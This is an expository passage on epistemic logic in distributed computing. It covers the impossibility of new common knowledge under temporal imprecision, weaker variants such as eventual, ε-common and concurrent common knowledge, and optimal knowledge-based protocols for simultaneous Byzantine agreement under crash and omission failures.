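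The round model has no such uncertainty about delays, so common knowledge can arise there, although failures may delay it.

### No new common knowledge without simultaneity

When a fact becomes common knowledge, the local states of all members of the group must change at the same moment. Halpern and Moses use this to prove a general impossibility result for systems with "temporal imprecision". In such a system, for any run r, time t and two processes i and j, and for every small enough delay δ, there is another run r′ in which everything i experiences up to time t happens δ later, while j's history is the same as in r.

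In a system with temporal imprecision, a fact is common knowledge at time t of a run if and only if it was common knowledge at the start of the run. Suppose that φ is common knowledge at time t of run r. Process j cannot distinguish this point from time t of run r′, so φ is common knowledge there too. But at time t of r′, process i has the same local state as at time t − δ of r, so φ was common knowledge in r at time t − δ. We can repeat this argument back to time 0, although the proof needs care because the permitted δ may shrink from one step to the next.

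Halpern and Moses show that small uncertainties about when processes start and how long messages take are enough to cause temporal imprecision. They argue that every practical system has such uncertainties.

More messages do not help either, even if the processes can work out exactly how long a round trip takes. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) compares two histories of a long correspondence between two processes whose clocks may disagree. In the first history, every message from the first process takes one time unit and every reply takes two. In the second, messages take two units and replies take one. The first process sees the same events at the same times in both histories. The second process sees the same events one unit later in the second history, but cannot detect the shift without a synchronised clock. The round trip takes three units in both histories,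 and neither process can find out how long each direction takes. So a fact can be common knowledge between them only if it was common knowledge at the start.

### The Halpern–Moses paradox

Simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and practical systems cannot gain any new common knowledge. Yet computers and people seem to coordinate all the time. By the argument above, even the muddy children never gain common knowledge of their father's announcement, because each child takes a slightly different amount of time to hear and understand it. Gonczarowski and Moses add that internet delays prevent any new idea in an online meeting from becoming common knowledge. Two people who shake hands on a deal have the same problem, because their nerve signals take an uncertain amount of time to travel.

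Fagin and colleagues reply that the answer depends on how finely we model time. The father's statement becomes common knowledge if we model time in rounds, because all the children hear it in the same round, but not if we model time in milliseconds. They test whether the coarser model is good enough for a given purpose by checking whether the protocol also meets its specification in the finer model.

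Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds, varying each time, to process what someone says. Each child has to answer "yes" if it knows whether it is muddy and "no" otherwise. A child who sees k muddy foreheads can answer "no" to the first k questions and "yes" after that. This rule works in both the coarser and the finer model, provided that no child hears another's answer before giving its own, so the coarser model is adequate for this task. If the children also had to answer at exactly the same instant, the coarser model would not be adequate, because they would succeed in it but fail in the finer one. This reply justifies reasoning with common knowledge when small differences in timing do no harm, but it does not make exactly simultaneous action possible.

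Halpern and Moses also consider processes that act on beliefs that may briefly be false. In the example with one message, process 1 could treat φ as common knowledge as soon as it sends the message, and process 2 as soon as it receives it. If delivery is slow, process 1 is wrong for up to ε seconds. But neither process can detect the error, because everything it observes is consistent with instant delivery.

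Halpern and Moses call such an assignment of beliefs internally knowledge consistent. The beliefs must be correct throughout some subset of the runs, and every local state that occurs in any run must also occur in a run from that subset. In the example, the subset consists of the runs with instant delivery. The beliefs would no longer be consistent if the processes shared a clock and process 2 reported the message's arrival time, because process 1 could then discover that it had been wrong.

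A false belief can do harm even if no process ever detects it. When several sites commit the same database transaction at slightly different times, their records briefly disagree. Halpern and Moses call this a "window of vulnerability". The disagreement is harmless only if nothing in the system has to act on the records during that time.

### Common knowledge tied to events

Gonczarowski and Moses resolve the paradox by changing the definition of common knowledge. For each process i, they choose a local event ψᵢ, which is an event that i always recognises when it occurs. They replace Kᵢφ with the condition that ψᵢ occurs at some time in the run and process i knows φ whenever ψᵢ occurs. "Everyone knows" then means that this condition holds for every process in the group, and common knowledge still requires every finite number of repetitions of "everyone knows".

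In the example with one message, we can choose the sending of the message as process 1's event and its arrival as process 2's. Let φ now be the fact that process 1 started with 0, and suppose the message includes this fact. When process 1 sends the message, it knows that process 2 will know φ when the message arrives. When the message arrives, process 2 knows that process 1 knew this when sending it, and so on. Every level of this knowledge holds however long the message takes, as long as it is certain to arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses illustrate this with a carrier pigeon that takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note. The definition requires only that in every run either all the chosen events occur, possibly at different times, or none do, which they call co-occurrence.

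The new definition agrees with the old one when knowledge does not change over time, and some important consequences of the old one still hold. For example, Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior beliefs cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event. Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of this theorem for their definition.

The new definition also applies to two generals who want to attack together at sundown. Each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns that conditions will be favourable and sends an emissary, who is certain to reach the other in one to two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown. Under the old definition, they don't have common knowledge of the conditions until sundown, which is too late to prepare. Under the new one, they have it between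 the emissary's departure and arrival, so the first general can start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when he arrives.

These generals still attack at the same moment only because both can see the sun go down. The redefinition explains how they can prepare for a joint action without simultaneous knowledge, but not how they can act at the same instant without a shared signal, so the theorem of Halpern and Moses still holds. The redefinition also does not help when messages may get lost, because the sender then cannot know that the message will arrive.

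### Does coordination need common knowledge at all?

Some philosophers doubt that people have common knowledge even of things in plain view. *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) discusses in detail Lederman's example of a game show with two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, who can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat between them. If the sailboat's mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If the mast is shorter, or if only one of them presses, whoever pressed loses $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, and it seems obvious that both can see it is tall enough.

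However, neither can judge the height exactly. Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 290 cm tall to Columba. In that case, for all she would know, it looks 280 cm tall to Roman. After twenty steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. The chain for delayed messages has the same form, but with small differences in time instead of height. Lederman concludes that people practically never have common knowledge, because their knowledge is inexact almost everywhere. If this is right, everyday coordination cannot depend on common knowledge.

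Bozdag and Roy accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in the usual sense. They argue that the height of the mast can still be public in a sense that goes back to David Lewis, the philosopher who introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969. Lewis's definition uses reasons to believe instead of knowledge. A fact B is common knowledge in this sense if there is some state of affairs A, such as the open view of the stage, that satisfies four conditions:

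- If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it does.
- Anyone who has reason to believe A also has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe A.
- Anyone who has reason to believe A has reason to believe B.
- The members of the group share standards of reasoning, so each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions from A.

Together these conditions give everyone a reason to believe B, a reason to believe that the others have such a reason, and so on without end. Roman can have a good reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and that Columba has reason to believe it too, without ruling out every alternative, so the chain of possibilities does not undermine Lewis's kind of common knowledge. Bozdag and Roy assume that the scene on the stage satisfies the conditions and do not present their formal model as a general theory of reasons.

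People who can accept a small risk may coordinate without common knowledge if they have good reason to expect the others to act. This does not affect the proof that simultaneous action requires common knowledge, because the proof concerns protocols that must never let one process act alone.

### Weaker coordination needs weaker knowledge

Many systems do not need perfect simultaneity, and Halpern and Moses defined weaker forms of common knowledge to match weaker kinds of coordination. All these definitions follow one pattern. Ordinary common knowledge of φ is a solution for X of the equation

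X ≡ E(φ ∧ X),

which means that X holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and X. The equation has other solutions too. For example, a fact that is false everywhere also satisfies it. Common knowledge is the greatest solution, or greatest fixed point, because it holds at every point where any other solution holds.

We get a weaker form of common knowledge by replacing E with a weaker condition and again taking the greatest fixed point. Halpern and Moses defined ε-common, timestamped and eventual common knowledge this way. Panangaden and Taylor's *Concurrent common knowledge* (1992) added a form for systems with no usable notion of time.

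| Form | Equation | Condition that replaces "everyone knows φ" | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common | X ≡ Eᵋ(φ ∧ X) | Some interval of length ε contains the present, and each process knows φ at some time within it | All act within ε of each other |
| Timestamped | X ≡ Eᵀ(φ ∧ X) | Each process knows φ when its own clock reads T | All act when their own clocks read T |
| Eventual | X ≡ E◇(φ ∧ X) | Each process knows φ at some time in the run, whether past, present or future | If one acts, all act at some time |
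| Concurrent | X ≡ Eᶜ(φ ∧ X) | Each process knows that φ holds at some consistent cut of the run that includes its current state | All act along one consistent cut |

The induction rule for common knowledge still works if we replace E with the weaker condition E◇. So to prove that φ is eventual common knowledge whenever ψ holds, it is enough to show that ψ always implies E◇(φ ∧ ψ).

Suppose a broadcast channel delivers each message to all processes within ε seconds of each other. A process that receives a message knows that all the others receive it within ε seconds of its own receipt, and that they will know the same about everyone else. It is then **ε-common knowledge** that the message was sent. Two generals whose messenger always arrives within ε seconds can therefore attack within ε seconds of each other if A attacks when the messenger leaves and B attacks when the messenger arrives.

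If the message takes either no time or exactly ε, the generals can halve this gap. A waits ε/2 after sending the message and then attacks, so B attacks either ε/2 earlier or ε/2 later. But if there is no limit on delivery times, the generals cannot guarantee that they will attack within any fixed time of each other, even though every message arrives.

ε-common knowledge of φ does not imply that φ is true at the present moment. If φ changes from true to false during the interval, Eᵋφ and Eᵋ¬φ can both hold.

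Suppose the clocks of two processes differ by at most δ, and messages take at most ε. When its clock reads t, process 1 sends a message and states in it that the message will arrive by T = t + ε + δ on both clocks. Each process knows, when its own clock reads T, that process 1 sent the message and that the other process knows this when its clock reads T. The processes have **timestamped common knowledge**, although their clocks may reach T at different moments. In the terms of Gonczarowski and Moses, this is common knowledge tied to the event that a process's own clock reads T.

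The strength of timestamped common knowledge at time T depends on the clocks. If they always agree, it is ordinary common knowledge. If they differ by at most ε, it implies ε-common knowledge. If each clock is only guaranteed to reach T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

A round number can also serve as a clock reading. Real processes may finish round 3 at slightly different moments. If the decision value is common knowledge at the end of round 3 in the round model, the real processes have timestamped common knowledge of it, with "the end of round 3" as the timestamp. Results about simultaneous decisions in the round model apply to real systems in this sense.

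**Eventual common knowledge.** If a channel delivers every broadcast to every process, but with no limit on the delay, then each recipient knows that all the others receive the message at some time and will know the same. The fact that someone sent the message is eventual common knowledge. The generals can then arrange an attack in which each is certain that the other will attack at some time. Similarly, if a decision by one nonfaulty process guarantees that all the others will eventually decide the same value, that value is eventual common knowledge. (The condition for *optimal* eventual agreement uses a different notion, continual common knowledge, which is generally stronger than ordinary common knowledge.)

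Even eventual coordination requires reliable delivery. Halpern and Moses prove that if any message may get lost, neither general can ever attack, even if the other only has to attack at some later time.

### Coordination along a consistent cut

In an asynchronous system, processes have no shared clock and messages may take arbitrarily long. A process cannot tell what the others are doing at the same moment, but it can reason about cause and effect, because a message cannot arrive before it is sent. Panangaden and Taylor therefore replace moments in time with consistent cuts. A cut consists of one local state for each process in a run. It is consistent if it includes the sending of every message whose arrival it includes. A process cannot tell from its own state whether a consistent cut containing that state describes a single moment of real time.

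In this setting, Kᵢφ means that φ holds at every consistent cut, in any run, that includes i's current state. Panangaden and Taylor add an operator Pᵢφ, which means that φ holds at some consistent cut of the *same* run that includes i's current state. Eᶜφ holds if KᵢPᵢφ holds for every process i. To act along a single consistent cut, processes need concurrent common knowledge of φ, which is the greatest fixed point of X ≡ Eᶜ(φ ∧ X).

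One message is enough to create concurrent common knowledge. Suppose process 1 sends process 2 a message that is certain to arrive, and there is no other communication. The state of process 1 just after sending and the state of process 2 just after receiving form a consistent cut. At this cut, it is concurrent common knowledge that the message has arrived. Yet process 1 never knows that the message has arrived, because as far as process 1 can tell, it may still be on its way. The message's arrival is therefore not even eventual common knowledge.

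In a larger network, a process that knows φ can send a marker to all its neighbours, and its state just after doing so becomes its part of the cut. Every other process does the same when it first receives a marker, except that it need not send one back to the sender. If each channel delivers messages in the order they were sent, no later message can overtake a marker, so the resulting cut is consistent. As long as the first process can keep φ true in the meantime, φ becomes concurrent common knowledge.

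Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm uses such markers to record the state of a whole network while it is running. This can help detect deadlocks, for example. A deadlock that exists before the algorithm starts will appear in the snapshot, and a deadlock in the snapshot will still exist after the algorithm finishes.

Concurrent common knowledge is weaker than ordinary common knowledge, but neither weaker nor stronger than ε-common knowledge or eventual common knowledge. Panangaden and Taylor show this with a system in which process 3 may send a message to processes 1 and 2, with a known limit on delivery times. Processes 1 and 2 also exchange unrelated messages at random. When process 3 sends its message, the fact that it did so immediately becomes ε-common knowledge. It never becomes concurrent common knowledge, because process 1 cannot rule out that an unrelated message will make the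 intended cut inconsistent.

### When every finite level is not enough

For ordinary common knowledge, the fixed point is equivalent to the infinite list Eφ, E²φ and so on. For eventual common knowledge, the fixed point implies the corresponding list, E◇φ, E◇E◇φ and so on, but the list does not imply the fixed point.

Halpern and Moses show this with the two generals. Let φ be the fact that General A wants to attack, and take a run in which every message is delivered and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever. Eᵏφ holds after the kth delivery, so every formula with a finite number of E◇ operators in front of φ holds from the start of the run. But φ is never eventual common knowledge. In a run where no message arrives, B never learns φ, so φ is not eventual common knowledge in that run. Halpern and Moses prove that, when messages may get lost, this rules out eventual common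 knowledge of φ in every other run with the same starting conditions.

The infinite list requires only that the generals reach each level at *some* time, so they may reach higher levels later and later without end. The fixed point requires a single time at which a general knows both φ and X, and X already implies all the levels. Similarly, a clock that counts up forever will eventually pass every number, but there is no time at which it has passed them all.

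Halpern and Moses use the fixed point as their definition because it matches the coordination they want to describe. In the run with endless acknowledgements, every statement in the infinite list is true, but the generals still cannot safely attack.

Whether the fixed-point definition of ε-common knowledge is equivalent to the infinite list of levels of knowledge depends on the model of time. Halpern and Moses let time take any real value, and then the fixed point can be stronger than the list. Fagin and colleagues count time in whole numbers and find that the two are equivalent, because an interval of length ε then contains only finitely many moments and the times at which higher levels hold cannot keep changing indefinitely.

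### The logic of eventual common knowledge

Kuznets, Randrianomentsoa and Studer give a complete set of axioms and rules for eventual common knowledge in *Axiomatizing Eventual Common Knowledge*. Their language has an operator Kᵢ for each process, an operator □ meaning "at all times in this run", and an operator C◇ for eventual common knowledge. The abbreviation E◇φ means that, for each process i in the group, Kᵢφ holds at some time. This definition does not depend on the order of events, so the models can represent a run as an unordered collection of moments.

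Apart from ordinary propositional logic, the system has these axioms and rules:

- Kᵢ and □ respect implication. For example, if Kᵢ(φ → ψ) and Kᵢφ hold, then Kᵢψ holds.
- □ obeys the other axioms of S5 as well.
- C◇φ implies E◇(φ ∧ C◇φ).
- If φ is provable, then so are Kᵢφ and □φ.
- If it is provable that ψ implies E◇(φ ∧ ψ), then it is provable that ψ implies C◇φ.

Kuznets and colleagues prove that this system is sound and complete, so a formula is provable exactly if it is true in all their models. They also show that every unprovable formula is false in some finite model. The logic is therefore decidable, meaning an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is provable.

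The models don't restrict which situations a process considers possible, so a process can "know" something false. According to the paper, its completeness proof is easy to adapt to more restricted models. The axioms don't cover messages or failures, so anyone verifying a particular protocol has to add this information.

Kuznets and colleagues also show that the fixed point differs from the infinite list, and their example does not involve communication. Their model contains infinitely many chains of situations, each one situation longer than the last. The chains all begin in the same run, but at different moments. A fact p is true everywhere except at the end of each chain. At every situation before the end, each process considers only the next situation in the chain possible. For any finite number of levels, some chain is long enough for that many levels to hold at its beginning. But p is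 false at the end of every chain, so p is not eventual common knowledge.

Eventual common knowledge also permits fewer inferences than ordinary common knowledge. Suppose a lamp is on at one moment and off at another, and at each moment everyone knows whether it is on. Then it is eventual common knowledge that the lamp is on, even while it is off. Let q be a statement that is always false. While the lamp is off, "if the lamp is on, then q" is true and everyone knows it, so this implication is also eventual common knowledge. But q is not, although it follows from the other two statements.

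Halpern and Moses note that eventual common knowledge does respect implication if processes remember their complete histories and we consider only facts that stay true once they are true. In agreement problems, facts about initial values and past decisions are of this kind.

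## What must the nonfaulty processes know to decide simultaneously?

Two generals who attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking. Simultaneous Byzantine agreement (SBA) requires the same kind of coordination, but only among the nonfaulty processes, so they are the group that needs common knowledge. We will call this set N.

Unlike the pair of generals, the group of nonfaulty processes changes from run to run. A process may not know whether it belongs to the group, because it may crash later or, with general omissions, may be unable to tell whether the sender or the receiver is at fault for a missing message. A group whose membership depends on the point is called an indexical or nonrigid set.

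### Why the obvious definition fails

Moses and Tuttle rejected the obvious definition of "everyone in N knows φ", which requires Kᵢφ for every process i that is in fact nonfaulty, because it does not match what the nonfaulty processes can do together. Under this definition, common knowledge of φ would require every finite number of repetitions of "everyone in N knows", as before.

An example with general omissions shows the problem. Suppose there are four processes, of which at most two are faulty. Processes 1 and 2 start with 0, and processes 3 and 4 start with 1. Messages between 1 and 2 always arrive, and so do messages between 3 and 4, but no message ever gets from one pair to the other. Two runs fit this description:

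- In run X, processes 3 and 4 are faulty. They fail to send to the other pair and fail to receive from it.
- In run Y, processes 1 and 2 are faulty in the same way.

Every process receives the same messages in both runs, so none of them can distinguish X from Y.

In run X, processes 1 and 2 must decide 0 because, as far as they can tell, processes 3 and 4 may also have started with 0, in which case validity allows only 0. By the same argument, processes 3 and 4 must decide 1 in run Y. Process 1 has the same local state in both runs, so it also decides 0 in run Y, although the nonfaulty processes decide 1. SBA allows this disagreement because process 1 is faulty in run Y.

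When process 1 decides 0 in run X, it therefore does not know that the nonfaulty processes are deciding 0. It also does not know that all nonfaulty processes know that some process started with 0, because in run Y processes 3 and 4 have seen only 1s. If processes 1 and 2 waited for common knowledge in this sense, they would never decide.

### Belief relative to being nonfaulty

In run X, process 1 does know something weaker. It knows that *if it is nonfaulty*, then the nonfaulty processes are deciding 0. Moses and Tuttle built their definition of common knowledge on conditional statements of this kind:

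- Bᵢφ means Kᵢ(i ∈ N → φ). Process i knows that if it is nonfaulty, φ holds.
- Eφ means that Bᵢφ holds for every process i in N.
- Cφ means that Eᵏφ holds for every k ≥ 1.

In the rest of this section, E and C have these meanings unless stated otherwise.

This definition removes some edges from the graph of indistinguishable points. An edge labelled i now joins two points only if process i has the same local state at both and is nonfaulty at both. Cφ holds at a point if and only if φ holds at every point reachable from it along these edges. No edge joins X and Y, because no process is nonfaulty in both.

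With this definition, the nonfaulty processes in run X can gain the common knowledge they need. Suppose every process sends its whole local state in every round. At time 2, process 1 knows that neither it nor process 2 received anything from processes 3 and 4 in round 1. If process 1 is nonfaulty, then processes 3 and 4 must be faulty, and process 2 must be nonfaulty because at most two processes are faulty. Process 2 can draw the same conclusions about process 1. By the induction rule, C now holds for the whole description of the situation, including the fact that some process started with 0.

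Bᵢ behaves like belief rather than knowledge, because Bᵢφ can hold when φ is false. In run Y, process 1 wrongly believes that the nonfaulty processes are deciding 0. Only a faulty process can be wrong in this way, since Bᵢφ implies φ whenever i is nonfaulty. If i knows that it is faulty, for example because another process reports a missing message, then Bᵢφ holds for every φ, including contradictions. By contrast, Cφ implies φ as long as there is always at least one nonfaulty process.

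If nonfaulty processes always know that they are nonfaulty, Bᵢφ and Kᵢφ are equivalent for them, and the two definitions of common knowledge agree.

The plainer definition is the right one for a stricter problem, uniform SBA, in which any faulty process that decides must choose the same value as the nonfaulty processes, in the same round. The example shows that uniform SBA has no solution for four processes if two of them may suffer general omissions, because processes 1 and 2 decide 0 and processes 3 and 4 decide 1 in the same run. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi compare the two definitions in *Common Knowledge and Agreement*, a chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). When processes send everything they know, the definitions are equivalent under crashes and sending omissions if t ≤ n − 2, and under general omissions if n > 2t.

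### A simultaneous decision requires common knowledge

The formula ∃v means that some process started with v. In any protocol that solves SBA, C∃v must hold whenever the nonfaulty processes decide v. The proof resembles the one for the two generals, with Bᵢ in place of Kᵢ.

Let δ be the fact that all nonfaulty processes are deciding v at this moment, and suppose that process i is deciding v. Because the protocol is deterministic, i also decides v at every point it cannot distinguish from the actual one. If i is nonfaulty at such a point, the specification requires all the other nonfaulty processes to decide v at the same time, so δ holds there. Therefore i knows that if it is nonfaulty, δ holds, which is Bᵢδ.

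If δ holds, every nonfaulty process i is deciding v, so Bᵢδ holds for each of them. Hence δ implies Eδ, and by the induction rule δ implies Cδ. By validity, and because at least one process is nonfaulty, δ also implies ∃v. This implication holds at every point of the system, so Cδ implies C∃v.

The argument would fail at its first step with the plainer definition, because a process that decides v knows that it is deciding v but may not know that any nonfaulty process is.

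The proof gives a weaker result for faulty processes. Whenever any process i decides v, BᵢC∃v holds, but if i is faulty, C∃v itself may be false. Process 1 is in this position in run Y.

The wording of validity matters if there are more than two possible values. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, and validity requires only that the processes decide v if all of them start with v. When the inputs are mixed, the processes may decide 2 even if none of them started with it. Deciding 2 requires only common knowledge that they did not all start with 0 and did not all start with 1.

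### Other simultaneous choices

Moses and Tuttle proved this result for a wider class of problems, which they call simultaneous choice problems. In these problems, the nonfaulty processes must simultaneously choose one of several actions. The specification defines when they must perform each action and when they must not. It permits an action if that action is not forbidden and no other action is compulsory. The nonfaulty processes can perform an action only when they have common knowledge that the specification permits it.

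In SBA, the nonfaulty processes must decide 0 if all processes started with 0, and 1 if all started with 1. They may therefore decide 0 unless all processes started with 1, that is, exactly when some process started with 0 (∃0). In the firing squad problem, the nonfaulty processes may fire exactly when some process receives a start signal.

A third example is weak Byzantine agreement, in which the processes must decide their shared initial value only if no process fails. If any process fails, the specification permits either value, so common knowledge of a failure is enough to decide either one, even if no process knows the others' initial values.

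### Common knowledge is also sufficient

The necessary condition can be turned into a knowledge-based program. In every round, each process i does the following:

1. If i has not yet decided and BᵢC∃0 holds, it decides 0.
2. If i has not yet decided, BᵢC∃0 does not hold and BᵢC∃1 does, it decides 1.
3. Whether or not it has decided, it sends its whole local state to all other processes.

The program works because all nonfaulty processes get the same results from these tests. For a nonfaulty process i, BᵢCφ is equivalent to Cφ. If Cφ holds, φ is true at every point that a chain can reach. Any chain that starts at one of i's alternatives is part of a longer chain from the actual point, so Cφ holds at those alternatives too, and i believes it. Conversely, if a nonfaulty process believes Cφ, then Cφ is true.

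We can now check each part of the specification. Let m be the first time in a run at which C∃0 or C∃1 holds.

- Simultaneity: before time m, both tests fail for every nonfaulty process. At time m, at least one test succeeds, and it succeeds for all of them. They therefore all decide in the next round, round m+1.
- Agreement: if C∃0 holds at time m, all nonfaulty processes decide 0 on the first line. If it does not, C∃1 must hold, and they all decide 1 on the second line.
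- Validity: C∃v implies ∃v, so some process started with the value they decide.
- Unique decision: both lines apply only to a process that has not yet decided.
- Termination: the nonfaulty processes decide in every run in which C∃0 or C∃1 holds at some time.

The order of the tests matters because both facts can become common knowledge at the same time. For example, if the inputs are mixed and nothing fails, the processes may gain common knowledge of all initial values at once. If each process then chose its own initial value, some would decide 0 and others 1. The program avoids this by giving 0 priority at every process.

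Giving 1 priority everywhere would work equally well and not change when the processes decide, because m is the first time at which *either* fact is common knowledge. In eventual agreement, however, the choice of priority affects when processes decide.

### What the program requires of faulty processes

The tests have Bᵢ in front of C because a process can only act on its own local state. In the example with general omissions, C∃0 holds in run X at time 2 but not in run Y. Process 1 has the same local state in both, so it cannot test for C∃0 directly. It can test for B₁C∃0, which has the same truth value in both runs. Moses and Tuttle's program tests for C itself, and the test may give any result when a faulty process uses it. As van der Meyden points out, they wrote it before there was a formal definition of knowledge-based programs, which requires every test to depend only on the local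 state.

Under this program, a process that discovers it is faulty decides 0 immediately, because it believes everything, including C∃0. It may do this long before the others, and even if no process started with 0. SBA permits this under the conditions used here, since validity and agreement apply only to nonfaulty processes.

The third line ensures that this early decision does no harm to the others. The faulty process continues to send everything it has recorded, and some of that information may not have reached the nonfaulty processes in any other way. (Van der Meyden shows that an early decision can delay the others in some protocols with smaller messages.)

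### Sending everything gives the earliest common knowledge

No protocol lets a process distinguish more combinations of inputs and failures than a full-information protocol does. Moses and Tuttle extended this result to common knowledge.

Let φ be a fact about the initial values and the failure pattern, such as ∃0. If Cφ holds at time m in a run of any protocol P, then it also holds at time m in the corresponding run of the full-information protocol.

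To prove this, take any chain of points at time m that starts from the run of the full-information protocol. At each step, some process i has the same local state at two points and is nonfaulty at both. Replace every run in the chain with the corresponding run of P. Process i still has the same local state at both points, by the result for single processes, and is still nonfaulty at both, because corresponding runs have the same failures. The new points therefore form a chain in the system generated by P.

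Since Cφ holds in the run of P, φ is true at the end of the new chain. Corresponding runs have the same initial values and failures, so φ is also true at the end of the original chain. This holds for every chain, so Cφ holds under the full-information protocol.

The restriction on φ is necessary. If no process sends any messages, it is common knowledge that process 1 does not know process 2's initial value. Under a full-information protocol, this is no longer common knowledge after the first round. More communication helps processes learn about the inputs and failures, but it can also make statements about what they don't know false.

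### The program is an optimum

Together, the two results imply that no SBA protocol ever decides earlier than the program. Suppose another protocol decides v at time m in some run. By the necessary condition, C∃v holds at that point. By the full-information theorem, C∃v also holds at time m in the corresponding run of the full-information protocol, so the nonfaulty processes running the program decide by time m. This holds for every run and every other protocol, so the program dominates them all.

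The same argument shows that the program terminates. For crash and omission failures, some SBA protocols always decide within t+1 rounds. Common knowledge of some initial value must therefore arise by time t+1 under a full-information protocol, and in some runs it arises much earlier.

This comparison assumes that the program sends the same information as a pure full-information protocol. It does, because the third line does not depend on the tests, and the local state at the time determines each decision. Adding decisions therefore does not change which runs a process can distinguish or what it knows about the inputs and failures. Circularity can give a knowledge-based program several implementations or none, but it does not arise here, for the same reason. The textbook chapter after *Common Knowledge and Agreement* shows that a very similar program has exactly one implementation under crashes,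 sending omissions and general omissions.

All optimum protocols decide at the same times, because each dominates the others. They can differ only in the messages they send, what faulty processes do, and which value they choose when the specification permits either.

A process can in principle carry out the tests by listing all possible histories and following the edges between them. Up to time m, there are at most 2^(2mn² + n) histories, even with general omissions. For four processes and three rounds, this bound is already 2¹⁰⁰. A practical protocol needs a simpler test that gives the same result, and whether an efficient one exists depends on the failure model.

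### Nonfaulty or not yet failed?

N leaves out processes that have not failed yet but will, and not all of the original papers use N. Van der Meyden found gaps in their reasoning about this point and clarified how the versions are related. Let A be the set of processes that have not failed *so far*. A contains N and can shrink during a run.

| Work | Group in the condition | Type of common knowledge | After a crash |
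|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and Moses | A | built from K | the process enters a special "crashed" state and stops acting |
| Moses and Tuttle | N | built from B | (omission failures only) |
| *Common Knowledge and Agreement* | A | built from B | the process keeps computing, but none of its messages get out |

Dwork and Moses refer informally to the nonfaulty processes in their introduction, but their proofs use the processes that have not yet crashed. *Common Knowledge and Agreement* uses the word "nonfaulty" for the members of A.

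The choice of group could affect both the problem and its solution. If the specification applies to A, a process that will crash in round 5 must decide with the others in round 3. If it applies to N, that process seems free to decide something else.

Van der Meyden proves that the two specifications are nevertheless equivalent for crash and omission failures, provided that at least one process is always nonfaulty. Since N is part of A, any protocol that meets the specification for A also meets it for N. For the converse, suppose a protocol meets the specification for N, and two processes i and j have not failed by time m in some run. The system also contains a run that is identical up to time m but in which i and j never fail, because this run has no more faulty processes than the original. Both i and j are nonfaulty in this second run, so if i decides v at time m, j must do the same. Their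 local states at time m cannot depend on later failures and are therefore the same in both runs, so i and j also decide together in the original run.

A similar argument shows that each test BᵢC∃v in the program has the same truth value whether we define B and C with N or with A. Suppose a chain of points at time m uses only processes that have not yet failed. We can replace each run in the chain by one with the same history up to time m and no new failures after that. All local states at time m stay the same, and every process that had not yet failed is now nonfaulty for the whole run, so the new chain uses only nonfaulty processes. Conversely, any chain that uses only nonfaulty processes uses only processes that have not yet failed.

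The remaining difference is that Dwork and Moses use ordinary knowledge, which in their model is equivalent to B for every process that has not crashed. A crashed process is in a special state, so a running process knows that it belongs to A, and the condition "if I belong to A" adds nothing. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* also describes the two programs as equivalent under crash failures.

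However, the equivalence can fail if a crash only disables a process's ability to send. The process still receives messages and makes decisions, and it may not notice that its own messages are no longer being sent. Since it does not know whether it still belongs to A, Kᵢ and Bᵢ can give different results, and so can programs that use them.

The condition with B does not depend on this detail of the model. Van der Meyden proves that BᵢC∃v is necessary for a simultaneous decision by any indexical group, and that the corresponding decision rule is correct for any group that never gains members. Everyone in such a group at the time of a decision also belonged to it earlier, so if one of them had already decided, the others would have decided then too.

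## How soon can a simultaneous decision be made when processes crash?

In simultaneous Byzantine agreement (SBA), the nonfaulty processes can decide on a value only when they have common knowledge that some process started with it. Dwork and Moses worked out exactly when this common knowledge arises if processes fail only by crashing and every process sends its whole local state in every round. The time depends only on when the processes discover crashes, and it is latest in runs without crashes.

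If the condition first holds at time m, after m rounds of messages, the processes decide at the start of the next round. We say that they decide at time m. We call a process a survivor at a given time if it has not crashed by then. Under crash failures, the decision condition is the same whether we define it with the survivors or with the processes that never fail.

### Why one round is not enough

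Suppose there are three processes, at most one of which may crash. All three start with 0, none crashes, and in round 1 each sends its value to the other two. At time 1 every process knows that all the values are 0, and therefore that 0 is the only value they may ever decide, but they still cannot decide. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) show why in *Reasoning about Knowledge* with a chain of ten situations at time 1. In each row of the table, the process in the last column is nonfaulty and has the same local state in the next situation.

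| Situation | Initial values of processes 1, 2, 3 | Round 1 | Cannot distinguish it from the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no crash | process 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | process 2 crashes after sending only to process 1 | process 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | process 2 crashes after sending only to process 1 | process 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | no crash | process 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | process 3 crashes after sending only to process 1 | process 2 |
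| 6 | 0, 1, 1 | process 3 crashes after sending only to process 1 | process 1 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 1 | no crash | process 2 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 1 | process 1 crashes after sending only to process 2 | process 3 |
| 9 | 1, 1, 1 | process 1 crashes after sending only to process 2 | process 2 |
| 10 | 1, 1, 1 | no crash | |

In situations 1 and 2, process 1 receives a 0 from process 2 and cannot tell whether process 3 received one too. In situations 2 and 3, process 3 receives nothing from process 2, so it cannot tell what value process 2 had. In situations 3 and 4, process 1 receives a 1 from process 2 and cannot tell whether process 3 did too. The first of these three steps removes process 2's message to process 3, the second changes process 2's value from 0 to 1, and the third restores the message. The next three steps do the same for process 3, and the last three for process 1.

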